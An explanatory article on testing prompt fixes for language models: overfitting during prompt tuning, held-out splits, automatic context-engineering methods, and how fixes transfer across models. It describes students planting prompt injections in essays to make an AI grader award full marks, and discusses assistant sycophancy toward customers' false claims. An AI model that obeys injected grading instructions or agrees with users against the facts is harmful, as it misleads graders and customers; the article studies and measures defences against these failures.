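Developers rarely get a fix right on the first attempt. The shop's developer might collect 20 conversations in which the assistant confirmed a false return period, add a sentence to the prompt and rerun them. The developer might then read the ones that still fail and reword the sentence until all 20 pass. Because the developer chose the wording to pass those conversations, the passes are poor evidence that the fix will work for the next customer.

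Adjusting a prompt's text to improve its score on a set of examples is much like training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. In both cases, the score on those examples is no longer a fair estimate of performance on others. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats the search for a prompt as fitting a finite training set, and warns that overfitting (fitting the examples at the expense of new cases) is common when data are scarce.

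Part of the inflation comes from the prompt's wording. After several rounds of tuning, the prompt may contain a line such as "If the customer mentions headphones and 60 days, point out that the limit is 30", which fixes one known failure and little else. *TextReg* (2026) describes how prompts grow longer this way and fill up with narrow instructions tied to particular samples.

The rest comes from choosing a wording that scored well partly by luck. Suppose ten wordings all have a true pass rate of 80%, and the developer tries each on 50 cases. If their results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average, but its pass rate on new cases will still be 80%. When all ten wordings face the same cases, their scores are partly correlated, so the inflation is smaller. It still grows with each further version the developer tries.

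In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured how much leaked test cases can affect accuracy. They built a tool in which one model uses another model's mistakes to rewrite that model's prompts. Accuracy on the test cases reached 95.3% when the rewriting model could see them, compared with 73.4% when it couldn't.

### Three sets of cases

The remedy is the one that machine learning uses for weights: divide the cases before writing anything, and give each set one job.

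| Set | Use | What the developer may read | How often to run it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing set | Finding failures and drafting wordings | Everything | As often as needed |
| Choosing set | Picking one version from several | Scores only | Once per serious candidate |
| Final test | Estimating the effect of the chosen version | Nothing until the choice is final | Once |

Only the final test set is held out, meaning that its cases played no part in writing, tuning or choosing the fix. A developer with 500 messages could use 60 to write the fix, 100 to choose between versions and 340 for the final test, which needs the most because it has to support the claim that the fix works. If the fix fails the final test and the developer reads the failures to improve it, those messages become part of the writing set, and the next version has to be tested on new ones.

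Mitra and Mahmud's results show why the score on the choosing set, the cases used to choose a prompt, cannot replace a final test. They had GPT-5 revise prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the choosing set but only 5.2 on the final test. Twelve of the 17 prompts improved accuracy on the choosing set, but three of those twelve reduced it on the final test.

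Many of the sets used to choose a prompt were tiny. On a legal task with GPT-4o mini, the returned prompt gained three cases, or 12 points, on the 25 cases used to choose it. On the 49 final test cases, it fixed eight answers and broke nine, for a net loss of one. Small sets can also underestimate a gain. On a test of following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 14.3 points on the 14 cases used to choose the prompt and 23.8 points on the 42 test cases.

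The original prompt should stay among the candidates throughout. Mitra and Mahmud's tool drops it once it has a first revision, and in two runs the tool returned a prompt that scored lower than the original on the cases used to choose between prompts.

The developer should assign messages to the sets in whole groups, so that all variants of a situation, all messages from one customer or all questions from one template go to the same set. If the 500 messages are 50 situations with 10 variants each, random shuffling will put nearly every situation in all three sets, and the final test will mostly measure how well the fix handles situations the developer has already studied. Messages can also be grouped by date. For competition mathematics, Mitra and Mahmud tuned on problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested on those from 2025. Examples used in the prompt also have to come from the writing set.

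When every question in a dataset follows one template, a held-out split can't show whether a fix works on other kinds of questions. Every question in MiddleMatch, a retrieval benchmark, gives a list of names and asks which one stands between two others. Changing the names doesn't change the kind of question, so a high score is evidence only about that template. *TextReg* notes that even with ordinary data, a tuned prompt can hold up on held-out cases from the same source and still do worse on harder variants or related tasks. For the shop, a few dozen messages from another channel, such as transcribed phone calls, would be a useful extra check.

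### How automatic context engineering works

The division of data matters even more when software does the rewriting, because it can try hundreds of versions overnight. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* gives a common description of such methods. They look for the context π that scores best on a dataset:

π* = arg max V(π; D)

D is a set of questions x with reference answers y, and V is the measured performance. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal over the whole distribution of tasks, as Mei and colleagues do, and adds a fixed limit on the number of runs. A developer wants good performance over that whole distribution, but a program can only search with the data it has. Overfitting is the gap between performance on that data and performance over the whole distribution.

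Each round of the search has three steps:

t = LLM(x, π_old)

e = E(x, t, y)

π_new = φ(all the e, guided by V)

First the model answers the questions with the current context, which produces a record t of each attempt. Then a model reads the record and the reference answer and extracts a lesson e. In the shop, the lesson could be "The assistant accepts the customer's number when the customer sounds certain." The last step, φ, consolidates the lessons into new text. The program scores the new text, keeps the best-scoring version and repeats the process. Four published methods implement these steps differently.

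*TextGrad* (2024) takes its terms from neural network training, where an algorithm passes errors backwards to work out how each weight should change. According to *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025), a sentence stating whether the answer matched the reference takes the place of the error. A model uses that sentence to write advice on improving the prompt, called a textual gradient, and another call applies the advice. The same loop can revise other text, and *TextualVerifier* (2025) lists code and molecules as examples.

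GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a population of prompts and splits its data into one part for feedback and another for selection. In each round it picks a prompt, runs it on a few feedback cases and gives the attempts, scores and any error messages to another model, which writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same few cases, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those with the top score on at least one selection case, so a prompt that is mediocre on average can still be picked if it solves a case the others fail. With the model Qwen3-8B on four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points, while always revising the top scorer gained about 6.

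*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, a method that builds a list of short items called a playbook. One model attempts the tasks, a second draws lessons from the attempts, and a third turns the lessons into new items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. Each item has counters for how often it helped or misled. The design avoids a failure Zhang and colleagues saw in an earlier method, where a model rewrote the whole context at every step. At step 60 that context had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached without added context.

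*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces TF-GRPO, which imitates a training algorithm that samples several answers to one question and scores each by how far it is above or below the group's average. TF-GRPO also samples a group, typically five answers, but has a model compare the good ones with the bad ones and write down what made the difference. The model then adds this lesson to a pool of experiences, modifies or deletes an old one, or leaves the pool unchanged. TF-GRPO skips groups in which every answer earned the same score.

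| Method | Text it produces | Source of the lessons | How the text changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextGrad | System prompt | Criticism of each answer | Revises the latest version |
| GEPA | System prompt | Attempts, scores and error messages | Rewrites one prompt from a varied population |
| ACE | List of items with counters | Successes and failures | Adds and updates items, merges duplicates |
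| TF-GRPO | Pool of experiences | Comparison of several answers to one question | Adds, deletes or modifies entries |

### The gains their inventors report

These are the main published results, as percentages of tasks solved or average scores. The TextGrad row comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who ran TextGrad to compare it with GEPA.

| Method | Model | Tasks | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
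| TextGrad | GPT-4.1 Mini | Average of six | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | The same six | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| GEPA | Qwen3-8B | The same six | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld, errands across simulated apps | 42.4 | 59.4 |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Two tasks on financial reports | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| TF-GRPO | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 67.9 | 73.3 |
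| TF-GRPO | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | WebWalkerQA, searching websites | 63.2 | 67.8 |

The gains are large for methods that do not change the model's weights, and the TF-GRPO run for mathematics cost about 18 dollars. It also included a control worth copying, in which the researchers asked the model to write the same number of tips without attempting any problems. Those tips did not help, so the benefit came from the attempts rather than from having more advice in the prompt.

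The same papers also contain weaker results. Agrawal and colleagues report that scores drop less from validation to test with GEPA's instructions than with prompts from earlier methods. But a variant of GEPA that merges candidates lowered Qwen3-8B's score on IFBench, a test of following unusual constraints, from 36.9% to 28.2%. ACE depends on good feedback. On one of the finance tasks, learning during use without the correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. TF-GRPO lowered the score of a smaller model, QwQ-32B, on a subset of the web searches from 27.5% to 25.5%, and the researchers suggest that the method needs a capable model. But that subset had 51 tasks, so the drop amounts to one task, as does the gain they report for DeepSeek.

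### An independent comparison

The original tests of the four methods had almost no benchmarks in common, so their results are hard to compare. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* compared the methods on three models with about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Ministral-3-8B. It used five datasets: MiddleMatch, IFBench, AppWorld, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents). Each dataset had separate training, validation and test cases, and the researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

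They compared the methods with two simple baselines. One was an instruction to solve the problem step by step. The other was a set of three of the model's own successful solutions, chosen at random and placed in the context.

In a first round with Qwen3 on four of the datasets, GEPA, ACE and TF-GRPO improved the score every time on validation data, which the methods used to choose their final text. TextGrad lowered the validation score by more than 15 points on HotpotQA, and the researchers left TextGrad out of the remaining tests.

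Much of the validation improvement did not appear on the test data. With Qwen3 on IFBench, ACE gained more than 20 points in validation but only 0.6 on the test. Across three models and five datasets, the best of the three methods beat the better baseline by more than a point in 7 of 15 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 5, none of which involved Qwen3. This count slightly overstates the methods' advantage, because it picks the best of three methods by test score and compares it with the better of only two baselines. No method was best in every setting. On AppWorld, ACE was the best of the three with Ministral and the worst with Qwen3.

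Each method also wraps the question in its own template, so part of its lead can come from the text it started with. The reported scores allow the two parts to be separated for the five significant wins (in points, rounded):

| Setting | Best method | Lead over the better baseline | Lead before optimisation | Change through optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiddleMatch, Gemma | GEPA | 12.9 | 5.5 | +7.4 |
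| MiddleMatch, Ministral | TF-GRPO | 9.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 |
| IFBench, Gemma | GEPA | 6.9 | 8.2 | −1.2 |
| IFBench, Ministral | GEPA | 8.2 | 7.4 | +0.8 |
| HotpotQA, Ministral | ACE | 4.2 | 1.1 | +3.1 |

On IFBench, nearly all of the lead with Ministral comes from GEPA's starting prompt. With Gemma, the starting prompt had a larger lead than the optimised prompt that replaced it. Optimisation contributed much to only three wins, and two of those are on the dataset with a single template.

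A poor starting text can also make optimisation look better than it is. GEPA produced the largest gain in the study, raising Ministral's score on MiddleMatch by 22.2 points, from 37.4% to 59.6%, but simply asking for step-by-step work gave 62.0%. Anyone testing an automatic method should compare its result with the starting text and with the best simple prompt they can write by hand.

### When the methods helped, and why

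The researchers suspected that the methods work best when a model keeps failing in the same way. To check, they had a model describe the cause of each failed attempt in one sentence. They then converted the sentences into vectors and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of failure a sample contains. For 50 failures, the score is 1 if all have the same cause and 50 if no two are alike.

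Across models, datasets and methods, more varied failures went with smaller gains. The correlation was −0.5, so diversity accounted for about a quarter of the variation in gains. The relationship was significant for GEPA and TF-GRPO but not for ACE, perhaps because ACE adds items without rewriting the old ones. Diversity varied mostly between datasets, and there were only five, so the correlation depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. A second analysis that adjusted for dataset and starting score still found a negative association. Using more model calls or tokens in the search had no significant relationship with the gain.

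This suggests sorting the failures in the writing set by cause before drafting a fix. If most of the shop's failures involve customers who give the wrong number of days, one sentence may cover them. If the failures are spread over opened packaging, gift receipts, sale items and delivery costs, a single principle will probably help less, and the developer may need several fixes.

Some of the successes came from following instructions about answer format more closely. HotpotQA's grader accepted only exact matches, so Ministral was often marked wrong for giving the right answer inside a longer sentence. The optimised contexts repeatedly told it to be brief. When the researchers added one instruction to be brief to both the starting and the optimised contexts, ACE's gain with Ministral fell from 3.1 points to 0.9. Across all settings, however, the instruction made no significant difference to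 the gains.

The mathematics results for Gemma show the same effect more clearly. Gemma often solved a problem but did not put the answer in the required box. TF-GRPO raised its score on MATH500 from 67.7% to 73.8%. The researchers then had another model extract the final answers from the attempts marked wrong. Counted this way, Gemma had solved about 91% of the problems before optimisation and 92.6% after it, so the gain fell from 6.1 points to 1.5.

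A better format is an improvement if other software has to read the answer, but it is wrong to report it as better mathematics. Developers who need a particular format can often enforce it in code. Scoring content and format separately shows which of them a fix has changed.

### What small models leave undecided

GEPA's published results conflict most directly with the comparison, because both used Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. Agrawal and colleagues report a rise from 42.3% to 62.3%, while the comparison found a loss of 1.5 points. However, the two experiments used different systems. Agrawal and colleagues optimised several prompts, including one for writing a second search query after reading the first results. The comparison put the relevant documents straight into the context, mixed with irrelevant ones, so it had no search step that better instructions could have improved. On IFBench, where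 neither experiment involved a search, the results are closer. Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of 1.7 points, and the comparison found a loss of 0.4.

Model size may explain the difference for ACE. Zhang and colleagues used it to raise the score of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, from 63.7% to 76.2% on the standard AppWorld test tasks. On tasks from the same split, the small models' results ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 4.4. Zhang and colleagues also cautioned that HotpotQA often needs only short, general instructions, so ACE's weak results there with two of the three models are not surprising.

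The comparison included runs of GEPA and TF-GRPO on larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion parameters. At that size, there were large gains on MiddleMatch but no reliable gains on MATH500 or HotpotQA. There was also no steady trend across five successive generations of Qwen models. These runs left out ACE and AppWorld, however, so they do not settle whether a large model can learn useful lessons from long tasks with tools, where the ACE paper reports its biggest gains.

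Most of these benchmarks also have answers that a program can check. Tests for flattery and bias usually don't, so an automatic method would have to learn from a grader's judgments, and it could overfit to the grader's habits as easily as to a small set of cases.

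## Testing the fix on every model that will use it

Suppose the shop's added sentence has passed its final test on one specific model version. The shop then decides to send easy questions to a cheaper model and keep a third model, from another company, as a backup. All three will receive the same system prompt, but nobody has tested the sentence on the two new models.

Transfer is how well a fix keeps its effect on a model, task or setting other than the one it was developed on. Here the shop's original model is the source model and the other two are target models. A later version of the original model would also be a target model. In published tests, some fixes worked better on a target model than on the source model, some did almost nothing, and a few made the fault worse.

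### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each fix, labelled by its source model, and a column for each model that runs it. Each cell gives the change the fix makes on that model, compared with the same model without it:

Δ(A→B) = score of B with A's fix − score of B without it

Cells where A and B are the same model show a fix's effect on the model it was developed for, and the other cells show its effect on different models. The shop has only one fix, so its matrix has one row. With three models, it needs six sets of runs, one with the sentence and one without for each model.

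Developers are tempted to skip the baseline runs, but these show whether the fix helped each model. Suppose the sentence cut the false confirmation rate from 20% to 9% on the original model, and the cheaper model's rate is 12% with the sentence in place. If the cheaper model's rate was only 10% without the sentence, the fix has not helped there and may have done harm, even though the 12% alone would suggest that it transferred almost completely.

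Comparing the gains in two cells takes more data than estimating each gain. In the earlier worked example, the gain was 11 points with a standard error of 2.8. Suppose the cheaper model gains 5 points with the same standard error. Its interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5, so the gain is significant on the first model but not on the cheaper one. The difference between the two gains is 6 points. If the estimates are independent, that difference has a standard error of 4.0 and an interval from −1.8 to 13.8, so the data do not show that the models respond differently to the fix.

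### One detection prompt on four models

In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tuned a prompt that detects prompt injection, which is text placed in a document to change what a model does with it. The documents were student essays graded by a language model, and some students had inserted instructions to get full marks. The method alternates between improving the attacks against the detection prompt and improving the prompt against the attacks. It ran for eight rounds on GPT-4.1 Mini with 50 generated essays. The final test used 143 real essays with injections and 100 without, all from a course at National Taiwan University.

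The first prompt asked the model to look for content that did not fit the task. The final one names particular kinds of manipulation, such as indirect appeals and conditional statements, and tells the model to report an injection whenever it is in doubt. Liu and colleagues then ran the prompts unchanged on three other models. The figures are for the first and final prompts:

| Model | Injections detected | Clean essays flagged | Detected minus flagged, final prompt |
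| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (source) | 8% → 84% | 1% → 11% | 73 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1% → 15% | 0% → 0% | 15 points |
| Gemini Flash | 62% → 98% | 19% → 8% | 90 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% → 39% | 0% → 0% | 39 points |

The paper calls the third model Gemini 2.5 Flash in its detection results and Gemini 2.0 Flash in its false-alarm results, so the figures in that row may come from two different models.

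Measured by the share of missed injections it recovered, the final prompt worked best on Gemini Flash, a model it was not tuned for. It recovered 95% of the injections that Gemini Flash had missed with the first prompt, compared with 83% for the source model, 36% for Flash-Lite and 14% for Nano. The source model had the largest gain in percentage points, 76 against 36 for Gemini Flash, but Gemini Flash already caught 62% with the first prompt and could have gained at most 38.

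The last column helps show whether a prompt only makes a model flag more essays of every kind. A model that flagged every essay would detect 100% of injections, but it would also flag 100% of clean essays, so the difference between the two rates would be zero. Nano almost never flags a clean essay, but it rarely flags an injected one either. With only 100 clean essays, a measured false-positive rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

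Results from the earlier rounds show that testing on the source model can reveal little about how a fix will work on a target. GPT-4.1 Mini, the source model, wrongly flagged between 9% and 12% of clean essays in every round. Gemini Flash wrongly flagged 13% after the first round, 49% after the second, 27% after the seventh and 8% after the eighth. A developer who tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini and stopped after the second round would have missed the increase on Gemini Flash.

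The first prompt is also a weak baseline. A hand-written prompt detected 64% of the injections and flagged 9% of the clean essays. The improvement over this reasonable alternative was 20 points, compared with 76 over the first prompt. For the target models, Liu and colleagues compare the fix only with the first prompt, so a simple hand-written prompt might have done as well as the fix on some of them.

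### Prompts tuned to one model's failures

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger matrix of models and prompts in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They ran GEPA, the optimiser that rewrites a prompt using a model's own failed attempts, separately on 11 models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families. Then they gave each model the prompts tuned for the other ten. The models had to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither, on 400 test items from a deliberately difficult dataset.

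Moving a prompt from one model to another lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points compared with the target model's own baseline, across 110 combinations of models. Moving a prompt from model A to model B also had a different effect from moving one from B to A.

On this task, prompts tuned for one model did very little for the others and lowered their scores slightly, by an average of 1.4 points, or about six items out of 400. On average, 90.4% of a target's answers stayed the same, so about 38 answers changed in a typical cell. Chance alone can then move a single cell by up to about 3 points in either direction, so most individual cells probably deserve little attention. The average is less affected by chance, although all the cells share the same 400 items.

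Chlenski and colleagues also tested whether a given prompt affects the same items in different models. They gave all 11 models the same ten prompts and measured how much each prompt shifted a model's confidence in each answer. For each pair of models, they then computed r², the share of the variation in one model's shifts that a linear fit to the other model's shifts explains. The average was 0.09. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, r² was 0.84 for the confidence itself but only about 0.10 for the shifts. Two models that seem almost interchangeable on a benchmark can therefore respond to a new prompt in largely unrelated ways.

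Noise could partly explain low figures like these, but in a related experiment the researchers ruled it out as the main cause. They deleted one sentence at a time from prompts containing a passage and a true-or-false question, and compared the effects across models. The median r² between models was 0.45, while repeated runs gave at least 0.91. The models' answers were more closely correlated, at 0.72, but much of that came from agreement on which statements were true. On questions whose correct answer was "true", the r² was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for the effects of deletions.

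Testing on a similar or cheaper model can help the shop weed out poor wordings, but it cannot replace a test on the model that will run the fix.

Shortening a prompt on one model can also make it less likely to work on other models. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, started with a 1,749-character prompt that used a worked example to show models how to turn programming requests into lists of logical constraints. For each of six models, a program deleted pieces of the prompt as long as the model still produced the same output for two test inquiries. On average, it removed 65% of the characters. The researchers then ran every shortened prompt ten times on every model.

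At a temperature of 0, 22 of the 30 combinations of different models gave usable output, and those 22 reproduced an average of 78.1% of the constraints that the full prompt had produced. Counting the eight failed combinations as zero lowers the average to about 57%. At a temperature of 0.5, for which the program had produced a new set of shortened prompts, 28 combinations gave usable output, and the average including failures was about 70%.

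| Model that shortened the prompt (temperature 0) | Remaining length | Targets with usable output | Average on those targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | About 153 tokens | 5 of 5 | 88.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | About 90 tokens | 5 of 5 | 96.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | About 63 tokens | 0 of 5 | – |

The 63-token prompt worked only on Qwen-2.5-32B, the model it was shortened for. At the higher temperature, the program cut that model's prompt to about 97 tokens, and this version worked on all five other models, with an average of 93.4%. Six models and one narrow task are not enough to establish a minimum length, and temperature changed along with length. Still, the result is consistent with the program having removed text that one model could do without and others needed.

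Models sometimes did better with a prompt shortened on another model than with one shortened on themselves. Qwen-2.5-72B reproduced 90.8% of the constraints from the prompt shortened on itself, but 100% from three prompts shortened on smaller models. Alfageeh and colleagues suggest shortening prompts on a model whose shortened prompts also work well on other models, which is sensible advice for anyone who trims a shared system prompt to save tokens.

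### Contexts that carried over

The results are better for contexts that add knowledge. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) introduce MCE in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*. In this method, one agent revises the instructions for building a context, and a second agent follows them to write files and code. The researchers used both MCE and ACE, the method that collects lessons in a playbook, to build contexts for DeepSeek-V3.1, then moved those contexts to three smaller models. The three tasks were labelling figures in financial reports, naming a disease from a description of symptoms, and predicting criminal charges in Chinese cases.

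The table shows the change in points from each model's own baseline, with ACE first and MCE second. The legal task uses an F1 score from 0 to 100, which penalizes both missed and wrong labels.

| Model | Financial labels | Diseases | Criminal charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (source) | +13.0 / +17.0 | +15.5 / +25.5 | +29 / +34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +15.0 / +18.0 | +3.3 / +17.0 | −5 / +3 |
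| Qwen3-8B | +4.0 / +12.0 | +6.6 / +14.6 | +5 / +18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +47.0 / +48.0 | −0.5 / +18.4 | −1 / +2 |

The MCE contexts improved all nine results on the target models, while the ACE contexts lowered three, two of them by a point or less. Transfer was much stronger here than in the 11-model matrix, and some gains were larger on the target models than on the source model.

The paper summarises these results with two averages that are easy to misread. The first, a "relative drop", compares the target model's score with that of DeepSeek-V3.1. It is 43.4% for Gemma with MCE, even though the context helped Gemma on every task. Most of that figure reflects the difference between a small model and a large one. The second average is the relative gain over the target's own baseline, which reaches 172.6% for Gemma. The legal task has a third of the weight in that average, and Gemma's F1 score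 on it tripled from 1 to 3, which is still too low to be useful. Reporting each cell in points, together with its starting value, avoids both problems.

Ye and colleagues also left a chemistry task out of the transfer test because it was too hard for the smaller models and its contexts were too long for them to use. The decision is understandable, but transfer would probably have failed on that task, so the nine results are a favourable selection.

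Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, report another success. They trained a small model, SWEzze, to remove irrelevant code from the context of a model that repairs software. To create the training data, they cut down contexts as far as possible while Qwen3-Coder-30b could still write a patch that passed the tests. They then used the filter with three other models on 500 real software issues. The table shows the change in the share of issues resolved, compared with the same model and the full context, for SWEzze and three existing filters:

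| Change to the context | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWEzze | +4.4 | +2.0 | +4.6 |
| LongCodeZip | −0.2 | −0.2 | +3.6 |
| LLMLingua-2 | +1.2 | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| SWE-Pruner | −1.2 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| All supporting code removed | −1.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 |

SWEzze was the only filter that helped all three models. LongCodeZip helped only GPT-5.2, so a test on that model alone would have been misleading about the other two. SWEzze's 2-point gain on Qwen3-Coder-Next is ten issues and could be variation between runs. The comparison also has no result for Qwen3-Coder-30b itself, so it shows that SWEzze works on other models but not how much of its effect is lost on them.

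SWEzze is a trained program that selects text, so its success does not show that an instruction would transfer equally well. It may have worked across models because it removes code that no model needs for the repair. The last row of the table supports this, since deleting all the supporting code lowered no model's score by more than 1.6 points.

General advice about procedure falls between facts and behavioural instructions. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) collected programming problems on which reasoning at length before answering changed a small model's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Larger models compared the two attempts and condensed the differences into advice. For predicting whether a program will crash, the advice included tracing the code step by step with the actual values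 and reporting the earliest failure.

They produced such prompts for four small models from the Qwen and Gemma families and tried each prompt on the other models, comparing each target model with its own baseline on the same examples. They report that the prompts helped other models in some cases. In code generation, one of the four tasks, the test problems came from older releases of the benchmark than the problems used to write the prompts. A prompt that fails there may have failed to transfer to the other model, to the older problems, or to both. To tell which, the developer would also have to run the prompt on its source model with the same older problems.

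Together, these studies suggest that adding facts to a prompt or removing clutter from it transfers better than tuning its wording to a model's errors. This is a conjecture, because the studies used different models and tasks, and none compared the two kinds of change directly.

### Instructions against sycophancy

Sycophancy is undue agreement with the user, such as the shop's original fault of confirming a customer's false account of the returns policy. To establish that a wrong answer is sycophantic, the developer has to show that the customer's stated belief changed the reply, for instance by asking the same question with and without that belief.

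A fix that reduces sycophancy in one model can increase it in another. In a study from October 2026, third-person framing reduced sycophancy in Qwen but raised it by 13.5 points in Llama on one dataset. Averaging the two models' results would have hidden that increase. A developer who tested only Qwen would have had good evidence for the fix, even though it made Llama more sycophantic.

A longer instruction doesn't necessarily work better, either. In an audit from June 2026, a simple prohibition beat an elaborate protocol on 7 of 8 variants of Gemini. If the two were equally good and the variants were independent, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Gemini variants are also likely to resemble each other, so the result is evidence about one family. It is a good reason to include a one-line prohibition among the candidates, but it gives little reason to assume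 that the same line will win on GPT or Llama.

An instruction against sycophancy can also push a model too far the other way, so that it starts to contradict users who are right. A test made up only of false statements cannot detect this. Suppose two models run the shop's sentence, and every reply either confirms or corrects what the customer wrote. The figures are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
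| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms a false statement | 40% → 10% | 40% → 10% |
| "Corrects" a true statement | 2% → 3% | 2% → 25% |
| Wrong replies per 1,000 customers, 50 of whom misstate the policy | 39 → 34 | 39 → 243 |

Model B now contradicts a quarter of the customers who are right, and because most customers are right, its wrong replies increase sixfold. The two models would look identical in a test that used only false statements.

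Subtracting the two rates, as in the injection example, doesn't fully solve this because it gives both kinds of error equal weight. Model B's rate of correcting false statements minus its rate of correcting true ones rises from 58 to 65 points, which looks like an improvement. The developer should therefore report both rates and combine them using the proportions of true and false statements expected in real use.

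The simplest way to build such a test is to write pairs of messages. One message reads "I have 30 days to send these back, right?" and the other "I have 60 days to send these back, right?", and both come with the same policy paragraph, which allows 30 days. A model that reads the paragraph will confirm the first and correct the second. A model that always agrees will fail the second, and one that has learned to object will fail the first. Some pairs should use a 60-day policy instead, so that a model cannot pass by always preferring the shorter period.

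The set should also contain customers who are right for a reason the prompt's author did not expect, such as an exception for faulty goods. Otherwise the test covers only the easiest true statements, which a model is least likely to reject. Before running the test, the developer should set a non-inferiority margin for each model, which is the largest acceptable rise in wrongly corrected customers.

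### Why a fix fails on another model

Researchers and developers have proposed at least five explanations for poor transfer. They call for different remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Differences in baseline rates are the easiest to check because the matrix already contains them. They explain why Gemini Flash gained fewer points than GPT-4.1 Mini but ended up with better detection. They also explain Gemma 3 4B's 48-point gain on financial labels. Gemma started at 17%, while the others started between 56% and 59%, and with the same context all four finished between 65% and 75%. But baselines cannot explain the results for Nano and Flash-Lite, which had just as much room to improve as the source model. With the first detection prompt, Nano and Flash-Lite caught 1% and 4% of the injections, close to the source model's 8%.

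Two models can also fail equally often for different reasons. In the shop, one model may overlook the policy paragraph, while another considers it but still gives in to a confident customer. The instruction "Quote the text" would probably help the first more than the second. Chlenski and colleagues found a weak relationship between models' responses to the same prompt, which is consistent with this but does not show why any model failed.

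In programming, there is some reason to hope that a fix will transfer between models. Faisal and colleagues start from earlier evidence that programs written by different models fail on the same inputs unexpectedly often, and they designed part of their study to test whether a prompt transfers when the source and target models fail on the same examples. A developer can roughly check for this overlap from the baseline results alone, by comparing which cases each model fails. A shared fix is less promising if few cases overlap. Even when the same cases fail, the causes may differ, so it is worth reading some failures from each model.

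How developers trained a model to follow instructions is a plausible influence, but none of these studies isolates it. Doing so would require testing the same fix on two versions of one model that differ only in this training. The closest evidence, from Alfageeh and colleagues, is indirect. They found that model size accounted for 54% of the variation in how much of a prompt the program could delete, while model family accounted for 91%. However, their family variable had a separate category for each of the six models, so the 91% mainly shows that a model behaves similarly at two temperatures. The program could delete 16.5 points more of the text for Gemma-2-9B than for Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The two models differ in architecture, training data and instruction training, any of which could be responsible.

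The last two explanations are fit to the source model's quirks and limited capacity in the target. Both predict a large gain at home and a small one elsewhere, and the way to tell them apart is to tune a new fix on the target itself. Liu and colleagues did this by running their whole method separately on several models for four rounds. These are the results next to those of GPT-4.1 Mini's prompt from the same round:

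| Model | Transferred prompt: detected / flagged | Model's own prompt: detected / flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21% / 0% | 89% / 19% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 7% / 0% | 34% / 6% |

According to one table's caption, the right-hand results come from prompts transferred from GPT-4.1 Mini. But the paper's text describes them as separate runs on each model, and the paper reports results for the transferred prompts elsewhere, with different figures.

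Flash-Lite could clearly detect most injections, but the transferred prompt had made it report too few of them. Its own prompt corrected this but caused false alarms on about a fifth of the clean essays. This is good evidence that the transferred prompt fit the model poorly. Nano also improved but still missed two thirds of the injections. This suggests limited capacity but doesn't prove it, since a longer search or a different method might have found a better prompt.

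A model's ability to use a transferred context also depends on the task. With the MCE context, Gemma 3 4B came within ten points of DeepSeek-V3.1 on financial labels but reached an F1 score of only 3 on Chinese criminal charges. Neither result alone shows whether the model can use transferred contexts in general.

Ye and colleagues say MCE transfers better than ACE because its contexts are more compact, which makes them easier for small models to process, and because ACE tends to fit the errors of the model it learned from. Both explanations are reasonable, but the paper does not test them separately. Repeating the transfer with ACE's playbook cut to the length of MCE's context would help separate them. If ACE's losses disappeared, length was probably the problem, but if they remained, the more likely cause would be that ACE had fitted the first model's errors.

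If the cheaper model fails with the shared sentence but does well with one based on its own failures, the harness can give each model its own sentence, though the shop then has two fixes to maintain and test. If no wording works on the cheaper model, the shop can enforce part of the policy in code or send questions about returns to the original model.

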